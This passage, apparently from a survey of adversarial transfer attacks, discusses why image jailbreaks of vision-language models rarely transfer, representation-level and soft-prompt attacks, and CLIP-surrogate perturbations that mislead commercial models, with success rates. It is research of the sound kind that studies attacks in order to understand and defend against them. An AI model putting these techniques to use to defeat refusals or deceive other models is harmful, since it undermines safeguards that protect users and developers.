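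The same study attacked a foundation model using another copy of it with a different context. On LCLD, a dataset of loans, gathering more records from the same distribution helped the attacker more than obtaining the target's exact context, so limited knowledge of the context could be enough for an attack. As with text and speech, a surrogate that has learned from similar data can help even when the attacker lacks the target's own data.

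Most image transformations don't apply directly to tables, but small random noise might work on continuous columns if the attacker keeps related columns consistent. An attacker can average over several surrogates without knowing how the columns are related.

### Methods against kinds of data

In the table below, "helpful" and "unhelpful" describe measured effects on transfer. "Untested" means that no study discussed so far isolates the method's effect on that kind of data, not that the method fails there. For example, Olivier and colleagues attacked two speech models together but did not compare this with attacking one under the same settings. The image column relies mainly on the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues. No method is marked "unhelpful" in the other columns, but this is little evidence that the methods work there, because researchers have tried so few of them on other data and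 may be less likely to publish failures.

| Method | Images | Text | Speech | Tables and malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | Helpful | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Random noise or nearby points | Helpful | Untested | Helpful | Untested |
| Flat maxima | Helpful | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Several surrogates | Helpful | Helpful | Untested | Untested |
| Random variants of one surrogate | Helpful | Untested | Helpful | Untested |
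| A simpler surrogate | Helpful | Untested | Untested | Helpful |
| Transformations that keep the label | Helpful | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Blurring the gradient (TIM) | Unhelpful on undefended models | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| SGM | Helpful | Helpful | Untested | Untested |
| Altered gradients through activations (LinBP, BPA) | Helpful | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Token methods for vision transformers | Helpful | Untested | Untested | Untested |

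## When models share inputs but not representations

All the attacks so far produce an input for the target model, such as an altered photograph, sentence or recording. In principle, an attacker could instead alter a model's representations, the internal activations passed between its layers. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) claim in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks on inputs can transfer, but attacks on representations do not unless the two models' representations are geometrically aligned, so that the same direction has the same meaning in both. They developed this idea to explain a puzzling failure of image attacks on vision-language models.

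### Image attacks that did not transfer

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and outputs text. In the adapter-based design, a vision encoder turns the image into vectors, and a small network called a projector converts these into vectors that a language model can process alongside word embeddings.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tried to make images that jailbreak these models, meaning that they cause the models to comply with harmful requests. They used more than 40 open models, and each image had to work for many different requests. An image optimised against one model always succeeded on that model within 500 gradient steps, but it had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or language model. Images optimised against eight models at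 once succeeded on all eight in about as many steps, but failed on every model outside the group.

Partial transfer occurred only between near copies. In one test, four models started from the same encoder, language model and untrained projector, and differed only in how much extra data they were trained on. An image made to attack one model raised the harmful-compliance score on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. The attack did not transfer to a model whose developers had first trained the projector alone, then together with the language model. Attacks made on eight close relatives of a target transferred to it almost perfectly, except when the target was this model with two-stage training. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore suspected that the connection between the encoder and the language model affects transfer. They stress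 that they do not claim transferable attacks are impossible.

They also suggested that an image offers so many possibilities that each model may have its own solutions. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels can take about 10^1,900,000 different values, compared with roughly 10^100 for a short text attack. But attackers of image classifiers also choose from an enormous number of perturbations, and many of their attacks transfer, so the number of possibilities can't be the whole explanation.

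### Two networks that compute the same function

Gupta and colleagues start with a network that turns its input x into a representation φ(x) of H numbers and multiplies these by weights w. A second network stores the same information differently, through an invertible matrix Q, and adjusts its weights to compensate:

$$f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x), \qquad \tilde f(x) = (Q^\top w)\cdot\big(Q^{-1}\phi(x)\big) = w\cdot QQ^{-1}\phi(x) = f(x)$$

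The two networks give the same output for every input, including adversarial ones, so an attack on the input transfers perfectly. If the attacker instead adds δ to the representation, the outputs become

$$w\cdot\phi(x) + w\cdot\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad w\cdot\phi(x) + w\cdot(Q\delta)$$

These agree for every δ only if Qᵀw = w.

For example, two networks can each store the same two numbers, a and b, in a different order. The first stores (a, b) and outputs its first number, while the second stores (b, a) and outputs its second, so both output a. Changing the input so that a rises by 0.5 raises both outputs by 0.5. Adding 0.5 directly to the first stored number raises the first network's output by 0.5 but doesn't change the second's, because the second network's first number is b.

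To find out how much damage usually carries over, Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation or reflection and limit the Euclidean length of δ. The most damaging δ for the first network points along w. The transfer ratio, the effect on the second network divided by the effect on the first, is then

$$R = \frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. Since Qw points in a random direction, R averages zero, and the attack is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. The average size of R is

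$$\mathbb{E}|R| = \frac{\Gamma(H/2)}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\Gamma((H+1)/2)} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 512 dimensions, this is √(2/1608) ≈ 0.035, so the perturbation typically affects the second network 3.5% as much as the first. Even when the direction happens to be right, the attacker would need a perturbation about 28 times as long to do the same damage.

The paper describes the harm as falling exponentially with the number of dimensions, but its own formula shows that the average falls only as 1/√H. Quadrupling the dimensions to 2,048 halves it to about 0.018. What falls exponentially is a limit on the chance of a large ratio:

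$$P(|R| \ge t) \le 2\,e^{-(H-1)t^2/2}$$

For 512 dimensions, the chance that R exceeds 0.2 in size is below 1 in 13,000.

The argument also implies that attacking more surrogates would not help. If the target's rotation is independent of all the surrogates' rotations, any δ the attacker chooses points in a random direction relative to the target's weights.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation. Input attacks also transfer perfectly in the example because the two networks compute the same function by definition. Separately trained networks agree on most ordinary images but not necessarily on altered ones, so the proof doesn't explain why input attacks transfer between them. Ilyas and colleagues' account of shared non-robust features explains this better.

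### Ten networks that differ only in their random seed

In a test on real classifiers, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. Each reached about 95% accuracy. The team took 20 images of one class and looked for a single perturbation that would make a network assign them all to another chosen class. They added the perturbation either to the pixels or to the output of layer 1, 5, 7 or 9, and optimised it against one, three, five or seven of the networks.

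The pixel perturbations worked about as well on the remaining networks as on the attacked ones, or slightly worse. The hidden-layer perturbations worked on the attacked networks but rarely on the others. Larger budgets made them more effective on the attacked networks without improving transfer, and attacking more networks made no apparent difference, as the rotation argument predicts.

The exception was layer 1, where perturbations occasionally transferred to some extent. Gupta and colleagues suggest that representations have diverged less at that depth. This can't be the full explanation, because a random seed already decides which first-layer channel detects which pattern. Position may also matter, because a convolutional layer keeps the image's layout. A disturbance in the top left corner of the feature map corresponds to the top left of the image in every network, whatever the order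 of the channels.

The budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget allows changes of 64 levels, four times the usual limit of 16, so the success of the pixel attacks is less surprising. A pixel budget also has no obvious equivalent for hidden activations, so it is more useful to compare attacked and unattacked networks within each type of attack, where they differ clearly.

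### What happens when representations match

Language models allow a cleaner test of representational alignment. A soft prompt is a series of learned vectors that an attacker places in front of a text's embeddings. The vectors need not correspond to real words. Gupta and colleagues optimised soft prompts of 80 vectors to make one model comply with harmful requests, then inserted them into other models that use vectors of the same length. The prompts almost never worked across independently developed models. The researchers also tested 13 versions of one Llama model, the original and 12 checkpoints from further training on three datasets. Prompts optimised on one version often worked equally well on another.

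Two measures of similarity help to explain the difference. The average cosine between the two models' activations for the same text was above 0.9 for the related versions and below 0.05 for the independent models. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares which texts have similar representations in each model, so rotating one model's representation doesn't change it. CKA was above 0.99 for the related versions, but some pairs of independent models also scored about 0.99. Those pairs seem to organise information in much the same way but in different coordinates, which is close to the situation in the proof. The cosine is therefore more relevant for predicting whether a soft prompt transfers. However, the soft prompts' success varied a lot between random starts, even on the attacked model, which weakens this evidence.

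Language models receive text as tokens with a common meaning, but an adapter-based vision-language model uses its own projector to turn an image into vectors for its language model. Gupta and colleagues therefore regard an image given to such a model as closer to a perturbation of its activations than to ordinary input. In support, they found that text attacks made on two vision-language models could transfer to 14 others, although success ranged from 0% to 100%. When they passed 100 CIFAR-10 images through several models, no two models had similar representations just after the projector, but models built on the same language model had very similar ones by its last layer.

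The team moved the attack to the point just after the projector and optimised the perturbation against the language model alone, without realigning any vision-language models. These attacks transferred, which suggests that the projectors were blocking transfer. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that training the projector differently was enough to stop transfer.

However, the result doesn't fit a simple division between inputs and representations. The attack that transferred acted directly on activations, while the one that failed changed pixels. The proof treats a changed pixel as a changed input, so two models that computed the same function of image and text would both respond to it. The failure shows that the models respond differently to these unusual images. A later version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, puts less weight on where the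 attack acts and calls geometric alignment the deciding mechanism. It also proposes that misaligned connections between modules could serve as a natural defence.

### Attacks made on CLIP-type encoders

Other image attacks do transfer to vision-language models, including commercial ones whose internal design is secret. Most use surrogates from the CLIP family, encoders trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, take one photograph, say of a dog, and alter it until the encoders give it nearly the same vector as a second photograph, say of a bicycle. Their method, M-Attack, maximises the average cosine over K encoders:

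$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos\big(f_k(T(x+\delta)),\; f_k(T'(x'))\big)$$

Here x is the dog, x′ is the bicycle, f_k is encoder k, and T and T′ crop a random part of each picture and resize it. The attack uses three CLIP encoders and 300 steps. It succeeds if the commercial model describes the altered dog in terms similar enough to its description of the bicycle. GPT-4o judges the similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.3 counts. These are the success rates on 100 images:

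| Perturbation budget | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

The random crops are essential. When Li and colleagues used whole images instead, the altered photograph matched the second one most closely, as measured by the surrogates, but fooled the commercial models least often. I-FGSM overfits in the same way on classifiers.

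Success rates depend heavily on what counts as success. At a budget of 16/255, GPT-4o's description contained all the keywords for the second picture in only 13% of cases. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) requires a similarity of 0.8. By that standard, M-Attack succeeded 22.4% of the time on GPT-4o and 2.1% on the newer GPT-5.4, while the paper's own attack succeeded 54.3% and 17.7% of the time, respectively.

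Newer commercial models remain vulnerable to stronger versions of the attack. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) matches groups of image patches as well as whole-image vectors, and averages over copies with altered brightness and colour balance. The surrogates were three CLIP encoders, the small vision-language model InternVL3-1B, and DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. With a perturbation budget of 16/255 and a similarity threshold of 0.5, the attack had an average success rate of 75.0% on six commercial models, against 34.8% for M-Attack with the same surrogates.

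Jia and colleagues chose some of the attack's settings by its success on those six models, which a real attacker could do only by querying them. In fairer tests on five other models in August 2026, the attack's success rate averaged 66.7%. It was 61.4% on GPT-5.6 Sol, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Much of the improvement comes from averaging over transformed copies, a familiar technique that also helps against these models. In a smaller test on the original six models, removing the brightness and colour changes lowered average success from 85.5% to 67.5%, slightly more than removing the patch matching did. The technique depends on knowing which changes preserve a photograph's content.

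### Goals, encoders and budgets

The two groups of results look contradictory, but the attacks differ in several ways:

| | Schaeffer and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Comply with harmful requests | Describe a different picture | Describe a different picture |
| One image must work for | Many requests | One request for a description | One request for a description |
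| Surrogates | One or more complete models | Three CLIP encoders | Three CLIP encoders, InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 |
| Allowed change per pixel | Any | 16 levels | 16 levels |
| Transfer | Little or none, except to near copies | 29–95% | 56–81% on the models tested in August 2026 |

The perturbation budget can't explain the difference, because the attack that failed could change the image far more. Requiring one image to work in many situations is also unlikely to be the cause, because *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reports a single perturbation that fools many CLIP encoders, and the vision-language models built on them, across different images and tasks.

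Attacks probably transfer better between models with similar image encoders. According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), the open models LLaVA and OpenFlamingo both use the CLIP encoder ViT-L/14, so an attacker with that encoder already has part of the target. Other models use encoders that are less closely related or unrelated. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which studies image perturbations that make AI agents break price limits, reports success rates of 82% when the target uses CLIP ViT-L/14, 52% for EVA-CLIP, 45% for SigLIP and 39% for InternViT. These figures are rounded and the paper calls them preliminary, but they suggest that success declines gradually as encoders become less alike. However, Schaeffer and colleagues' images failed to transfer even between models with the same encoder.

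That leaves the attack's goal as the most likely explanation. An attack that makes a dog look like a bicycle moves the encoder's output towards vectors that real bicycles produce. Each model's projector and language model have already been trained to treat those vectors as a bicycle, so the attacker doesn't need to know how any particular projector works. A jailbreak image has no natural counterpart, and it may push the encoder's output to values that no photograph produces. Training doesn't push two projectors to handle such values similarly. The measurements on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this explanation, since the representations of ordinary pictures differed after the projectors but were similar by the end of a shared language model.

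None of these papers tests the explanation directly by using the same surrogates, targets and budget for both goals. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) may also count against the explanation. It reports that images designed to change a model's behaviour can transfer, and attributes earlier failures to overfitting to a single surrogate. Overfitting to one model can't explain why the eight-model attacks failed, but a better-designed objective might still find patterns that many models respond to.

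The findings on misdescription are therefore consistent with the rotation argument, but they show that image attacks on vision-language models can transfer. They also weaken the case for using misaligned connections as a defence. Misalignment may make it harder to override a model's refusals, but it does little to stop an attacker from making the model misdescribe an image.

### Internal signals and changes to the input

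Many of the methods in earlier sections use the surrogate's internal signals. SGM re-weights gradients between layers, FAUG adds noise to a hidden layer, and the intermediate level attack increases the change that a perturbation causes in a hidden layer. The attacker uses these signals only to choose a perturbation of the image, and the target then computes its own representation of the altered image, so none of these methods is a representation attack in the sense used here.

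Feature-level attacks make the difference especially clear. Their objective concerns the surrogate's hidden activations φ_s, but the variable they optimise is still the change to the input:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \|\phi_s(x+\delta) - \phi_s(x)\|_2$$

In the example of two identical functions, the resulting image would affect both networks equally, however the attacker found it. If Q is a rotation, the same perturbation would also move the representation furthest in both networks, because rotating two points doesn't change the distance between them. The CLIP attacks have the same structure but use a cosine instead of the distance.

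In *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)*, Liu, Wu and colleagues attribute the transfer of feature-level attacks to important features that different networks share. But the surrogate can still be a poor guide to the target when their representations differ. In *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) list such differences as one of two main obstacles to transfer. They vary the surrogate's weights and activations while optimising the image, which is another form of averaging over models. The result is again an altered image.

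### What the two models must have in common

For a generic method's examples to transfer, the attacker must be able to make the same change to both models, and both must respond similarly. Gradient alignment, for instance, is meaningful only if both gradients refer to the same input values. Two image classifiers satisfy the first condition because they receive the same pixels. Their internal coordinates can differ completely without preventing transfer, as the example with swapped numbers shows. If the attacker changes activations instead of pixels, the internal coordinates must match as well.

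The second condition means that input attacks also depend on some similarity in what the models have learned. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell et al., 2026) argues that text attacks on language models transfer because the models represent language similarly. Attacks in natural language transferred much more often than attacks that relied on ciphers. All the models could read both kinds of text, so a common input format was not enough.

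Momentum, averaging and the search for flat maxima can help an attacker find input changes that affect both models, but only if such changes exist. Whether they exist depends on the attacker's goal as well as on the models. For example, image changes that make one vision-language model mistake a dog for a bicycle may often transfer to a second model, while changes that make the first model comply with requests it was trained to refuse may rarely transfer.
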